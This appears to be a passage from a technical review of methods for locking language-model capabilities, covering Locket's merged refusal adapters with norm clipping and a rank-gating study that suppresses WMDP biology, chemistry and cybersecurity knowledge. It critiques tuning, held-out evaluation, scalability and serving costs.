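When the adapters have the same inputs and outputs, the two remaining pushes add up to 1.6, so a locked request still receives nearly the full strength of the stronger adapter. When they have unrelated inputs and the same output, the pushes don't combine on a request that needs only one capability. If the first adapter locks mathematics, its push on a mathematics problem falls from 1.6 to 1.28 when the service adds the SQL lock. Clipping can therefore weaken a lock that worked by itself, so a tester has to measure refusal again after merging.

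Clipping also can't repair adapters that cancel each other out. If the two corrections were exactly opposed, their sum would have a norm of 0.5, well under the limit, and the service would attach it unchanged.

The limit depends on every adapter the provider has trained, including those the client doesn't need. A new adapter with an unusually large norm would raise the limit for all existing lock sets and might bring back over-refusal. The provider could avoid this by keeping the limits fixed, or by retesting the old lock sets whenever it adds a capability.

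Anyone reimplementing the method should follow He and colleagues' pseudocode, which matches the steps above, not their main text. The main text divides the limit by the norm of a single adapter instead of the norm of the sum. In the aligned example, dividing by 2.0 would give a multiplier of 0.8 and leave the sum at 2.8, far over the limit.

A separate limit for each layer makes sense if a few layers cause most of the performance loss in merging, and *Predicting Mergeability* reports that a handful of upper layers usually do. A single multiplier low enough for those layers would weaken the refusal in all the others.

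### Locket against other ways of merging

He and colleagues compared their method with eight alternatives on DeepSeek-7B-Math. In each test they left one of the four capabilities open and locked the other three. Most of the alternatives delete some of each adapter's weights before combining the adapters. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, and DARE deletes weights at random. TIES deletes small weights and then, where the adapters disagree about a weight's sign, keeps only the values with the majority sign. Variants marked "SVD" compress the merged correction to a lower rank.

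Seven of the eight alternatives score 0.00 on the open task in every test, except that magnitude pruning scores 0.06 on summaries. That score may be only the partial credit that a plain refusal earns on this test. The eighth, DARE-TIES, combines random deletion with the sign vote and has the opposite problem.

| Open task | Its baseline | Open task, Locket | Open task, DARE-TIES | Average of the three locked tasks, no lock | Average of the three locked tasks, DARE-TIES |
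|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SQL | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Locket's average on the locked tasks is 0.00 in all four tests. He et al. also give 0.00 as the baseline for the locked tasks, presumably as a target, since the model without locks scores far higher. The fifth column therefore averages the baselines of the three locked tasks instead. DARE-TIES leaves a client with between 66% and 87% of that average on tasks that should be locked.

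A comparison of merging methods therefore needs results on both the locked tasks and the open task. Seven methods would look nearly perfect on the locked tasks alone even though they ruin the open task, and DARE-TIES would look nearly perfect if only the open task were measured.

Averaging the locked tasks also hides which lock failed. With SQL open, DARE-TIES averages 0.29 on the three locked tasks. That average could come from a complete lock on summaries with mathematics and general knowledge almost fully available, or from three locks that each leave about three quarters of the usual score. A provider would respond differently to each case, so a tester should report each locked task separately.

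The comparison favours Locket in one respect, because He et al. searched for a good τ for each lock set but ran the other methods at suggested settings. These were equal weights for simple addition and a density of 0.5 for TIES, which keeps half of the weights. They don't say whether equal weights means 1 for each adapter or a third for each of three, a threefold difference in strength.

Researchers who study merging normally set the strength by searching over multipliers. *αTransfer* (2026) tries 18 multipliers each for DARE and TIES, from 0.1 to 1.8. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) also sweeps the multiplier for every rival method that needs no training, and reports each method's best result. Other settings vary between studies. *Joint Null-Space Projection* uses a density of 0.2 for TIES, and its version of DARE deletes 90% of the weights, compared with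 50% for DARE in *αTransfer*.

The missing search matters because seven of the rivals failed by being too strong, and reducing their strength is the obvious fix to try. In the aligned example, multiplying a plain sum by 0.46 gives the same matrix as Locket's clipping. DARE-TIES, which was too weak, might lock properly at a higher strength. He and colleagues' results show that adding refusal adapters at standard settings fails badly and that clipping fixes it, but not that clipping beats a plain sum with one well-chosen multiplier. Tuning that multiplier on the same examples as τ would settle the question with little extra work.

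### The sweep over τ

He and colleagues tested a range of τ values on DeepSeek-7B-Math, with mathematics, SQL and summaries locked and general knowledge left open. At τ = 0 the limit would be zero and the adapters would have no effect, so the model would score 0.53 on MMLU and answer all the locked requests. Raising τ strengthens the refusals until the model stops answering locked requests. If τ is too high, the model starts refusing MMLU questions as well. They chose τ = 0.8, where the model refused all three locked tasks and MMLU stayed at its baseline.

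Their list of final settings gives 0.75 for the same lock set. The difference doesn't matter if every value from, say, 0.65 to 0.85 works equally well, but it could determine whether the lock leaks if only a narrow range works. A single chosen value doesn't show which is true.

Each lock set has its own τ, and the number of lock sets roughly doubles with every added capability. On DeepSeek-7B-Math, τ ranges from 0.5 for locking summaries alone to 0.9 for locking mathematics alone. He et al. give values for 14 of that model's 15 lock sets and 12 of the 15 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For DeepSeek-7B-Coder, they give only the SQL lock's τ, 0.45, although they also report scores for its combinations.

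*Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) reports that in ordinary merging, the best strength, a multiplier applied to the whole sum, falls as the number of tasks grows. It suggests that the cause is the growing norm of the combined corrections. Locket's strengths don't fall this way. On DeepSeek-7B-Math they average 0.70 for single locks, 0.79 for the five listed pairs and 0.81 for sets of three, and the full set of four has 0.75. One would expect this if clipping works as intended, because clipping already shrinks the sum as the norm grows. The slightly higher values for merged locks may compensate for the strength that each adapter loses in the merge, though differences this small could also come from noisy tuning.

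For the released adapters, He and colleagues use a simpler control, a scale that multiplies one adapter's correction by the same number in every layer.

| Lock on DeepSeek-7B-Math | τ in the paper | Scale on the download page |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| SQL | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Summaries | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| General knowledge | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A scale of 0.7 always removes 30% of the adapter's strength, whereas τ = 0.7 limits the adapter to 70% of the strongest adapter's norm, which may require no reduction. This difference could explain the gap for summaries, because a scale of 0.7 and a τ of 0.5 have the same effect if the summary adapter is about 71% as strong as the strongest one in each layer. He and colleagues may also have released a different adapter from the one they tested for the paper.

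The summary lock nearly failed unnoticed because He and colleagues first used a default scale carried over from elsewhere, and the model refused only a small fraction of the dialogues, as they explain on the page that FriendliAI hosts. They then swept the scale and chose 0.7, the smallest value at which the model refused every dialogue while the other three scores stayed within five points of their baselines. This rule is clearer than picking a "sweet spot" from a graph, because another team could apply it and get the same answer.

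### Reporting a curve instead of a point

A tester can run the sweep once and publish all the results. For each τ, perhaps from 0.4 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05, the tester records how often the model answers each locked task and how it scores on each open one, then plots one line per capability against τ. The lock that requires the most strength sets the lowest usable τ, and the open task whose score drops first as τ rises sets the highest.

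A wider range of working τ values gives a provider more room for error. For example, two merging methods might both reach full refusal with MMLU at 0.53, one for every τ from 0.60 to 0.90 and the other only at 0.80. Their best scores are identical, but a small change to the model or its prompts could push the second method out of its working range.

*Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (2024) provides a precedent by varying the settings of each merging method and plotting how performance changed. It numbered the settings from 0 to 10 so that methods with different controls could share a graph. Some methods were much more sensitive to their settings than others.

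Providers also weigh the two kinds of error differently. A provider that sells mathematics as an extra may accept that the model answers 2% of locked problems if this avoids annoying paying clients. One that locks a dangerous skill might give up several points of general knowledge to cut leaks from 1% to 0.1%. With the whole curve, each can choose its own τ. The curve also lets testers compare merging methods more fairly, because they can fix the leak rate at, say, 1% and see which method scores best on the open task.

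### Which examples to tune on

He and colleagues took their 100 tuning examples per task from the test sets, so they may have picked each τ partly by its score on questions that also counted towards the final results. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) describes the standard practice as choosing the strength on separate validation data and using the test set only to report the outcome. Its image-model experiments used 10% of the training data for validation.

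Choosing the best of several settings makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose seven values of τ are equally good, and any two of them give different results on 10% of the questions. On a sample of 100 questions, the top-scoring value would on average look about three points better than it is, by luck. This is one reason scores often fall somewhat when researchers move from the data they used for selection to held-out data.

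The effect on Locket's published scores depends on how many questions He and colleagues used for them. If they scored all 5,000 mathematics problems, the 100 tuning examples make up 2% of the total, and a lucky gain of three points on those examples would raise the overall score by 0.06 points. If they scored 1,000 problems that included the 100, the score would rise by 0.3 points. If they scored only the same 100, it would rise by the full three points.

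So reusing test questions probably did little harm, provided the final tests were large. The small sample is a bigger concern, because with only 100 questions a leak rate of nearly 3% can go undetected and neighbouring values of τ are hard to tell apart. Tuning on a separate set of the same size would make the reported scores independent of the choice of τ, but the choice would be no more reliable.

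A larger tuning set would do both, and the data are available. He and colleagues could have tuned the mathematics lock on 1,000 MATH training problems that the adapter never used. If the locked model answered none of them, that would put the leak rate below about 0.3%. SAMSum already has a validation split for this purpose.

*When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. The researchers choose which models to merge using 200 examples per task, choose the strength using another, non-overlapping 200, and keep the official test split for the final scores. For a mathematics test drawn from MATH, both development sets come from MATH's training data. Among the merges that improve both tasks on the validation examples, they choose the one with the best result on its worse task. If no merge improves both, they keep the original model.

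Most of this would carry over to locks. Judging each τ by its worst task would stop a gain in SQL from hiding a loss in mathematics. The fallback would need to change, however, because the original model has no locks and answers everything. If no τ met the required standard for a set of locks, the provider would have to train a single adapter for that set, add a filter, or not sell the set.

Some evidence suggests that tuning on familiar tasks gives a reasonable setting for others. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging* found that settings which did well on the tasks used in merging also tended to do well on new combinations of them, but it didn't test refusal adapters. New kinds of requests may need a higher strength to trigger a refusal, or may trigger an unwanted one at a lower strength, so a separate tuning set should include some reworded requests and some from skills outside the four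 datasets.

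## Locking many capabilities together

Once a provider has trained its adapters and chosen a τ for each lock set, it still has to check that every set works. A scalability test does this by repeating the refusal and utility measurements on larger lock sets. Let s₀(f) be the model's score on capability f with no lock, and s_L(f) its score with lock set L attached. For each L, the tester checks that

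> s_L(f) = 0 for every capability f in L, and
>
> s₀(f) − s_L(f) is small for every capability f outside L.

For summaries, a score counts as zero if it is no higher than the partial credit a plain refusal earns. The tester should report the largest loss as well as the average, because each client has only one lock set and doesn't benefit when the others work well.

### Every combination of four capabilities

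Four capabilities can be locked in 15 combinations. Besides the four single locks, He and colleagues tested all six pairs, all four sets of three, and the full set on the same three models. Every locked task scored 0.00. Password locking, by comparison, failed to block most of the mathematics on DeepSeek-7B-Math when only two capabilities were locked.

On that model, Locket also keeps all 16 open-task scores at or above their baselines, and mathematics gains up to five points. The table shows results for the other two models, with a dash for each locked task.

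| Locked | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: mathematics | SQL | Summaries | General knowledge | DeepSeek-7B-Coder: SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Mathematics, SQL | – | – | 0.34 | 0.73 | – |
| Mathematics, summaries | – | 0.93 | – | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics, general knowledge | – | 0.92 | 0.33 | – | 0.96 |
| SQL, summaries | 0.27 | – | – | 0.69 | – |
| SQL, general knowledge | 0.21 | – | 0.32 | – | – |
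| Summaries, general knowledge | 0.23 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.95 |
| All but general knowledge | – | – | – | 0.72 | – |
| All but summaries | – | – | 0.33 | – | – |
| All but SQL | – | 0.89 | – | – | 0.96 |
| All but mathematics | 0.23 | – | – | – | – |
| All four | – | – | – | – | – |

The largest loss is seven points, or a quarter of the baseline, on Llama's mathematics with SQL and general knowledge locked. The general-knowledge adapter seems to cause nearly all of this loss, rather than the combination of locks, because it lowers mathematics to 0.22 by itself. Adding the SQL lock gives 0.21, and adding the summary lock gives 0.23, with or without the SQL lock. Retraining that one adapter might therefore repair all four lock sets. Chance probably also accounts for some of the seven-point loss, since it is the worst of several dozen results.

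DeepSeek-7B-Coder's SQL score stays at 0.96 under the mathematics lock or the summary lock alone, but falls to 0.93 under both. Adding a third lock brings it back to 0.96, which suggests that damage doesn't simply build up with each adapter. He and colleagues tuned each set of locks separately, so the setting for that pair may have been a little too strong.

Llama's general-knowledge scores are harder to explain. Its MMLU score falls to 0.64 with only mathematics locked but rises to 0.73 when SQL is locked as well. If the mathematics lock makes the model refuse MMLU's mathematics questions, as He and colleagues suppose, it should still lower the score when the SQL lock is added. Perhaps clipping weakened the mathematics adapter enough for the model to answer those questions again, or a change in answer format added more points than the refusals removed. In the first case, a provider that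 counts those questions as mathematics would consider the model's answers a leak. Scoring the mathematics questions separately, with one lock and with two, would show which explanation is right.

He and colleagues later rechecked every combination for the adapters they released for DeepSeek-7B-Math. They report that each locked capability still drops to zero and each open one stays within five points of its unlocked score. They don't publish the scores for individual combinations, and this is the model that showed no losses in the original test.

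### The client who has paid for nothing

When all four capabilities are locked, all four scores are 0.00. A provider can't judge utility from this result, because no unlocked task is left to measure, and a model that refuses every message would score the same.

Providers may use the full set of locks more than any other, since it applies to every client on the free plan. In the service that He and colleagues describe, basic tasks such as text completion are free to everyone, so a free client should still be able to get a birthday message or a packing list. He and colleagues report no score for such requests with all the locks attached.

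A tester can close this gap with a task that no lock should block, such as responding to UltraChat conversations left over from training. The tester could remove any conversations that call for a locked capability, send 1,000 of the rest to the fully locked model, and count the refusals.

### A larger model

He and colleagues also tried three lock sets on the four-bit Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Every locked task scores 0.00. SQL stays at its baseline of 0.98 with mathematics locked, and summaries score 0.37 or 0.38, compared with a baseline of 0.37. General knowledge does less well, as a comparison with the smaller models shows.

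| MMLU score | No lock | Mathematics locked | Mathematics and SQL locked | Mathematics, SQL and summaries locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Math | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, four-bit | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the 70B model, the accuracy loss grows from two points to six as the provider adds locks. If the test had at least 1,000 questions, the 95% margin on the difference is at most ±3.6 points, so a six-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance. That loss raises the model's error rate from 19% to 25%, which means about a third more mistakes.

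He and colleagues call this a minor loss and attribute it to interference between mathematics and general knowledge. But all three lock sets include mathematics, so that overlap most directly explains the two points lost under the mathematics lock alone. The other four points are lost only when the SQL and summary locks are added, and neither task has much in common with a multiple-choice exam. This additional loss looks more like damage from merging, though it could also come from setting τ too high. The published list of settings has no values for this model.

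The trial therefore supports the claim that Locket can make a larger model refuse, but it is weaker evidence that merging stays harmless. It also leaves out the general-knowledge lock, which did the most damage on the 8B model.

### Eight capabilities

For a harder test, He and colleagues added five MMLU subjects: law, history, psychology, politics and philosophy. They started with mathematics, SQL and summaries locked on DeepSeek-7B-Math, then locked the subjects one after another. Scores on locked tasks are in brackets.

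| Test | No lock | Three locks | + law | + history | + psychology | + politics | + philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.02) | (0.00) |
| SQL | 0.93 | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) |
| Summaries | 0.23 | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.00) |
| Law | 0.35 | 0.35 | (0.00) | (0.00) | (0.09) | (0.10) | (0.00) |
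| History | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.46 | (0.02) | (0.12) | (0.09) | (0.00) |
| Psychology | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 | (0.08) | (0.11) | (0.00) |
| Politics | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.38 | (0.06) | (0.00) |
| Philosophy | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.34 | (0.00) |

With seven capabilities locked, Locket fails to block some of them fully and also weakens the only one left open. Law, history and psychology still score between 0.09 and 0.11, while philosophy, the open capability, falls from 0.49 to 0.34.

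The leaks are larger than they appear from the scores. If the model is as accurate as usual on the questions it answers, it still answers about 29% of the questions in law, 17% in history and in psychology, 14% in politics and 5% in mathematics. The client who has paid for philosophy loses 15 points, or 31% of the baseline.

A different τ probably wouldn't fix this set, because reducing the leaks would likely lower philosophy performance further. A tester would have to run the whole range of τ on these seven locks to confirm this. He and colleagues give no τ for any set that includes a subject lock.

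They describe the result as staying within a 15% bound, citing a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which merging about eight adapters reduced utility by at most 15%. The philosophy loss falls within that bound only when measured in percentage points. The bound is also a poor standard for leaks, because a provider can't use the loss researchers accept when merging useful skills to decide how many law questions a locked model may answer.

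#### Too many locks, or too much overlap?

He and colleagues blame the similarity of the five subjects, which all come from one exam. The losses on open subjects support this explanation, since one lock on a closely related subject did more harm than three locks on unrelated tasks. With mathematics, SQL and summaries locked, the five subjects lost two points on average. When law was locked too, the four subjects still open lost almost seven points on average. In the main test, by contrast, sets of three locks left this model's open tasks at or above their baselines.

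Overlap is a less convincing explanation for the leaks. Adapters that learn to refuse similar questions should reinforce one another, so locking psychology should make the model refuse law questions more firmly, but the law score rises from 0.00 to 0.09. Clipping might be responsible, since more adapters share the same limit on strength, although SQL and summaries stay at 0.00 under that limit.

The subject adapters may also have been weak from the start. Psychology scores 0.08 in the first set that locks it, and politics scores 0.06. He and colleagues don't report results for either lock alone, so readers can't tell whether merging broke these locks or they never worked fully. Testing each of the five subject locks separately would settle this with little extra work.

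Replacing the subjects with unrelated skills, such as translation, writing code or planning a journey, would show whether locks fail because there are too many of them or because they are too similar. If eight such locks worked, a provider would know to avoid selling the subjects of one exam as separate products. If they failed at six or seven, the merging method would be what limits the number of locks.

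The zeros in the last column don't show that the locks recovered. The philosophy adapter may have strengthened refusal on all exam questions, or He and colleagues may have chosen a higher τ because there was no open task left to protect.

### How many lock sets the tests cover

He and colleagues tested all 15 possible lock sets for four capabilities on two models. For eight capabilities, they tested eight of the 255 possible sets, or 3%. Each of these sets adds one capability to the one before it, so they tested only one set of each size, including one of the 70 possible sets of four.

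Counting scores instead of sets makes the gap clearer. Each capability is open in 127 of the 255 non-empty sets, so a complete test would include

> 8 × 127 = 1,016

scores on open capabilities. The sequence supplies 28. None of them is for mathematics, because every set in the sequence locks it, and the only one for SQL comes from the set with mathematics alone locked. There are eight ways to leave a single capability open, and the result for philosophy doesn't tell a client who bought only history what to expect.

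He et al. ran the eight-capability test on DeepSeek-7B-Math, whose scores had not dropped in the main test of combined locks. The result might be worse on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the general-knowledge lock lowered scores by up to seven points.

A tester who can't run all 255 sets could run the eight single locks, the eight sets that leave one capability open, and a random sample of the rest. If 60 randomly chosen sets all pass, the share of failing sets is probably below 5%, by the same calculation that gives an upper limit on the leak rate when a test finds no leaks. A provider can do better by testing every set it sells.

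Tuning work also grows with the number of lock sets. Eight capabilities need only eight adapters, but if each set has its own τ, a provider may have to choose up to 255 values. With four capabilities, trying seven values of τ on 100 examples per task takes 2,800 replies per set and 42,000 in all. With eight, it takes 5,600 per set and about 1.4 million in all. Using one τ for every set would avoid this work. On DeepSeek-7B-Math, the chosen values for two or more locks run from 0.6 to 0.9, so a tester could fix τ at 0.8 and see which sets fail.

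The whole Locket study, including the jailbreak attacks, took about 6,000 GPU hours on eight Nvidia A100s, which are common data-centre GPUs.

### Loading, storage and serving

Storage is a minor problem for a provider. At two bytes per weight, an adapter for a 7B model takes up about 240 megabytes, or 1.7% of the model's 14 gigabytes. Eight adapters need under two gigabytes, while 255 separately fine-tuned models would need about 3,600 gigabytes.

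He and colleagues measured speed on one A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, averaging five runs. Attaching an adapter took about 1 second and detaching it about 0.02 seconds. The first word of a reply arrived after about 3 milliseconds, however many adapters they had attached, because the service adds the merged correction to the weights beforehand. The model therefore does the same amount of arithmetic as it would without a lock.

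The 3 milliseconds look too short. To produce a word, the processor has to read all 14 gigabytes of weights, which takes 9 milliseconds on an A100 of this kind, at about 1,550 gigabytes per second. He and colleagues may have compressed the weights or timed only part of the process. They also don't say whether the 1 second for attaching an adapter includes merging and clipping several adapters, which the service has to do for most clients.

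Locket concludes from these timings that free and paying clients cost about the same to serve, and that selling capabilities separately is therefore economically feasible. This doesn't follow, because providers now save money by giving free clients a smaller model. With Locket every client uses the large model, so the free plan could cost more to run than it does now.

He and colleagues also claim that Locket scales to many clients, but they report no test with several clients connected at once. The missing test matters because the correction changes the working copy of the weights. While that copy carries one client's locks, it can't correctly serve a client with a different set.

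A busy service has three ways round this, each with its own cost:

- It can swap adapters between requests. At about a second per swap, ten clients with ten different lock sets would add ten seconds of waiting to each round of requests.
- It can keep a separate working copy of the model for each lock set. Two copies of a 7B model fill most of a 40-gigabyte processor, so this suits a company with a few price plans, but not one that lets clients choose any combination.
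- It can leave the shared weights alone and compute each client's correction separately during the reply. Requests with different lock sets can then run together, but the arithmetic grows with the number of locks. Joining seven rank-64 adapters gives a correction of rank 448, which adds about 22% more multiplications for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns.

Servers normally cut costs by processing many clients' requests as a batch, so that the processor reads the weights once for all of them. If the locks are part of the weights, only clients with the same lock set can share a batch. With 255 possible sets, many batches could shrink to one or two requests.

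He and colleagues mention vLLM, a program for serving language models, as a way to load adapters for each query and save energy, but they didn't test it. A suitable test would send a steady stream of requests from clients with, say, one, ten and 100 different lock sets, record the waiting time and the number of replies per second, and check that each client gets the right locks. If the service mixes up two clients' adapters for even one request, one client may get a capability they haven't paid for, and the other may be refused one they have paid for.

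## A held-out test of how locks combine

He and colleagues tuned each τ on questions from the test sets, so their scores for combined locks may be slightly too high. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) tested combinations more strictly. They held out part of every question set until they had finalized each lock, and they checked whether a locked model still held the answers internally. Their locks use rank gating, which switches off parts of a model instead of training it to refuse.

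### How rank gating works

A Locket adapter adds a product of two small matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W. Rank gating rewrites W itself as such a product. B and A are much larger here, because together they have to do nearly everything that W did. Their product is a sum of pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A, and the service can use only the first r of them:

> W(r) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

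*Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (2025) describes layers that keep the same shape but can do less when only some of their pieces are in use. In *No More, No Less* (2026), Rauba, Seputis, Vanagas and colleagues proposed using r, the number of pieces in use, to limit how much of the model each request can use.

Simply cutting pieces from a finished model ruins its output, because its developer trained all the pieces to work together. Rauba and colleagues therefore adapt the model first. Each training step runs the same text through the model twice, once at full rank and once at a random lower rank, and adjusts B and A to improve both sets of predictions. After this training, perplexity stayed close to its full-rank value at all but the lowest ranks.

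In that recipe, every matrix has the same rank at any one time. A lock on a single subject needs to weaken only a few matrices, so Vanagas and colleagues changed the training. In about half the steps, they lower one to three randomly chosen matrices to independently chosen ranks and leave the others at full strength.

They adapt the model once and then write a profile for each user, listing the rank of every matrix. Qwen3-1.7B, their main model, has 84 matrices that a profile can set, three in each of its 28 layers. Each matrix has ten possible ranks, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible profiles. The profiles they chose for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity each lower the ranks of only four or five matrices.

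Combining two profiles takes no tuning, because the service uses the lower of the two ranks at each matrix. If one profile sets a matrix to 1,024 and another sets it to 512, a user under both restrictions gets 512. The combined profile can never use a piece that either profile switches off. The service has no such rule for adapters, so it adds their corrections and then has to limit the sum.

The baseline also differs from Locket's. Removing a Locket adapter restores the developer's original model, whereas removing a profile restores the adapted model at full rank. If the adaptation made Qwen3 worse at history, comparing locked and unlocked scores would not show that loss.

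### Subjects to suppress and subjects to keep

The subjects to suppress come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

Vanagas and colleagues measure utility on seven MMLU subjects in two groups. The adjacent group contains college biology, chemistry and computer science, one neighbour for each suppressed subject. The distant group contains philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics. Losses in the adjacent group suggest that a lock also affects neighbouring subjects, and losses in the distant group suggest more general damage.

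They also limit the damage to fluency by requiring a profile's perplexity on MiniPile, a varied collection of text, to be at most 1.10 times its full-rank value. At that limit, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the actual next tokens is about 9% lower than at full rank.

The target score for a suppressed subject is about 25%. Unlike a model that refuses, a rank-gated model still picks a letter, so it will get about that score by guessing if it has lost the knowledge. The search for profiles gives no credit for pushing accuracy lower, since the model would have to identify the right answers to avoid them.

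A raw fall in accuracy is also hard to compare across subjects, because a model that starts at 42% has much less to lose than one that starts at 65%. For an unlocked score s₀ and a locked score s_L, a better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the lock removes:

> share removed = (s₀ − s_L) / (s₀ − 0.25)

This share is meaningless if the unlocked model is guessing, so Vanagas and colleagues test a subject only if the full-rank model beats chance by at least five percentage points and its margin of error stays above chance.

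The researchers have to search for a profile because nobody knows beforehand which matrices matter for chemistry. They lower one matrix at a time and measure the effect, then build combinations from the most promising results. Their scoring rule rewards suppression and heavily penalises a loss of more than one point on either MMLU group. They divide each question set in two before measuring anything. They use only the first part in the search, and use the second part once, after choosing the profiles.

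### What the held-out questions changed

The table gives accuracy on the subject that each profile should suppress, first at full rank and then with the profile applied.

| Profile | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy on search questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Share removed, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.09 | 68.4% → 60.9% | 65.1% → 61.3% | 9% |
| Chemistry | 1.10 | 52.8% → 36.8% | 47.8% → 42.5% | 23% |
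| Cybersecurity | 1.12 | 44.2% → 40.8% | 41.6% → 42.6% | None |

On new questions, the biology profile lost half its apparent effect and the chemistry profile lost two thirds. The cybersecurity profile had no suppressing effect. The search had compared a great many profiles on the same questions, so the winners were partly those that happened to fail on those questions. Vanagas and colleagues had tried to prevent this by resampling the search questions 1,000 times and preferring profiles that did well even in the poorer samples. But every resample came from the same questions, so resampling couldn't show how a profile would do on others.

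None of these profiles is a working lock. A user barred from hazardous biology would still get correct answers to 61% of the held-out questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The study is therefore evidence about how partial suppression behaves when locks are combined, not about whether rank gating can withhold a subject completely.

The profiles aren't very selective either. The next table shows percentage points lost on held-out questions, with a minus sign for a gain.

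| Profiles applied | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Adjacent subjects | Distant subjects | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12 |
| Biology, chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18 |
| Biology, cybersecurity | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.22 |
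| Chemistry, cybersecurity | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37 |

The biology profile lowers the chemistry score more than the biology score, and the cybersecurity profile lowers the scores in both other subjects while slightly raising its own. Chemistry seems easy to damage in almost any way. When the researchers started a chemistry search from the matrices that looked least specific to chemistry, it still found a profile that lowered the chemistry score by 7.4 points on the search questions.

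The adjacent group is too small to measure slight harm. The three single profiles appeared to raise scores in those subjects by 1.7 to 2.9 points on the search questions, but lowered them by 0.6 to 2.3 points on the held-out questions. MMLU has 344 test questions in the three subjects, so each half has about 172, and the held-out losses amount to one to four questions. The disappearance of the gains is a reason to distrust improvements measured on the questions used for selection, but losses this small can't be distinguished from chance.

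Cybersecurity may have been hard to suppress partly because the model knew little about it. Vanagas and colleagues lowered the 84 matrices one at a time to each of nine ranks. Among the 586 settings within the fluency limit, a strong one moved the model's preference for the right answer only about 36% as far in cybersecurity as the average for biology and chemistry. They then compared only questions that the full-rank model had answered correctly, 87 per subject. On those, cybersecurity behaved much like biology, and chemistry remained unusually fragile. They ran this follow-up on the search questions after seeing the held-out result, so it suggests an explanation but doesn't confirm it.

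SmolLM2-1.7B, from a different developer, gave similar results for biology and worse ones for chemistry. Its biology profile lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on the search questions and 6.1 on the held-out ones. Its chemistry profile lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the search questions but raised it by 4.1 on the held-out ones. Only the biology result was clearly different from zero.

### Does suppression survive further restrictions?

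A provider would like to know that a biology lock still works after it adds a chemistry lock. Vanagas and colleagues prove this for rank gating on one assumption, that restricting a model never raises its score. Write c for a profile, d for another, and c ∧ d for the combined profile that takes the lower rank at every matrix. Since c ∧ d is at least as restricted as either,

> accuracy(c ∧ d) ≤ the smaller of accuracy(c) and accuracy(d).

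If the biology profile keeps accuracy within three points of chance, every combination that includes it must do so too. The proof applies to any questions and any model, but its conclusion depends on the assumption.

The assumption is false in individual cases. In a sweep of 2,016 measurements, each for one matrix, one rank and one group of questions, lowering the rank raised accuracy 383 times, by up to 4.3 points. Some of those rises are surely noise, but others may be real, because a profile can remove pieces that were pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

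Small violations weaken the guarantee without destroying it. If adding a restriction can raise accuracy by at most two points, a lock that kept a subject within three points of chance will still keep it within five. So a tester needs to know how much accuracy rises for the combinations a provider would use.

The researchers combined thirteen profiles, including the three above, into 54 pairs and 24 triples. For each subject in a combination, they compared its suppression under the combination with its suppression under the single profile made for it, which gave 180 comparisons. The combination suppressed the subject less than the single profile did in 102 comparisons on the search questions, but in only 35 on the held-out questions.

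Selection again explains the reversal. The search picked the single profiles because they did well on the search questions, so luck inflated their scores more than those of the combinations. For example, if a profile truly removes five points but scored nine during the search, and a combination truly removes six but scored seven, the combination would appear to weaken the lock by two points when it strengthens it by one. The effect is clearest in chemistry, where adding the cybersecurity profile seemed to cut suppression from 16.0 points to 4.9 on the search questions, but suppression rose from 5.3 to 6.9 on held-out questions.

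In the held-out table above, every combination that includes a subject's own profile suppresses that subject more than the profile does alone. In the wider test, suppression was weaker in 19% of comparisons on Qwen3 and in 17 of 36 on SmolLM2, but most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the only significant effects the researchers found were increases in suppression, such as a further 6.9 points for biology when they applied all three profiles to SmolLM2. Adding restrictions therefore tends to preserve suppression, but a provider would still have to test the combinations it uses.

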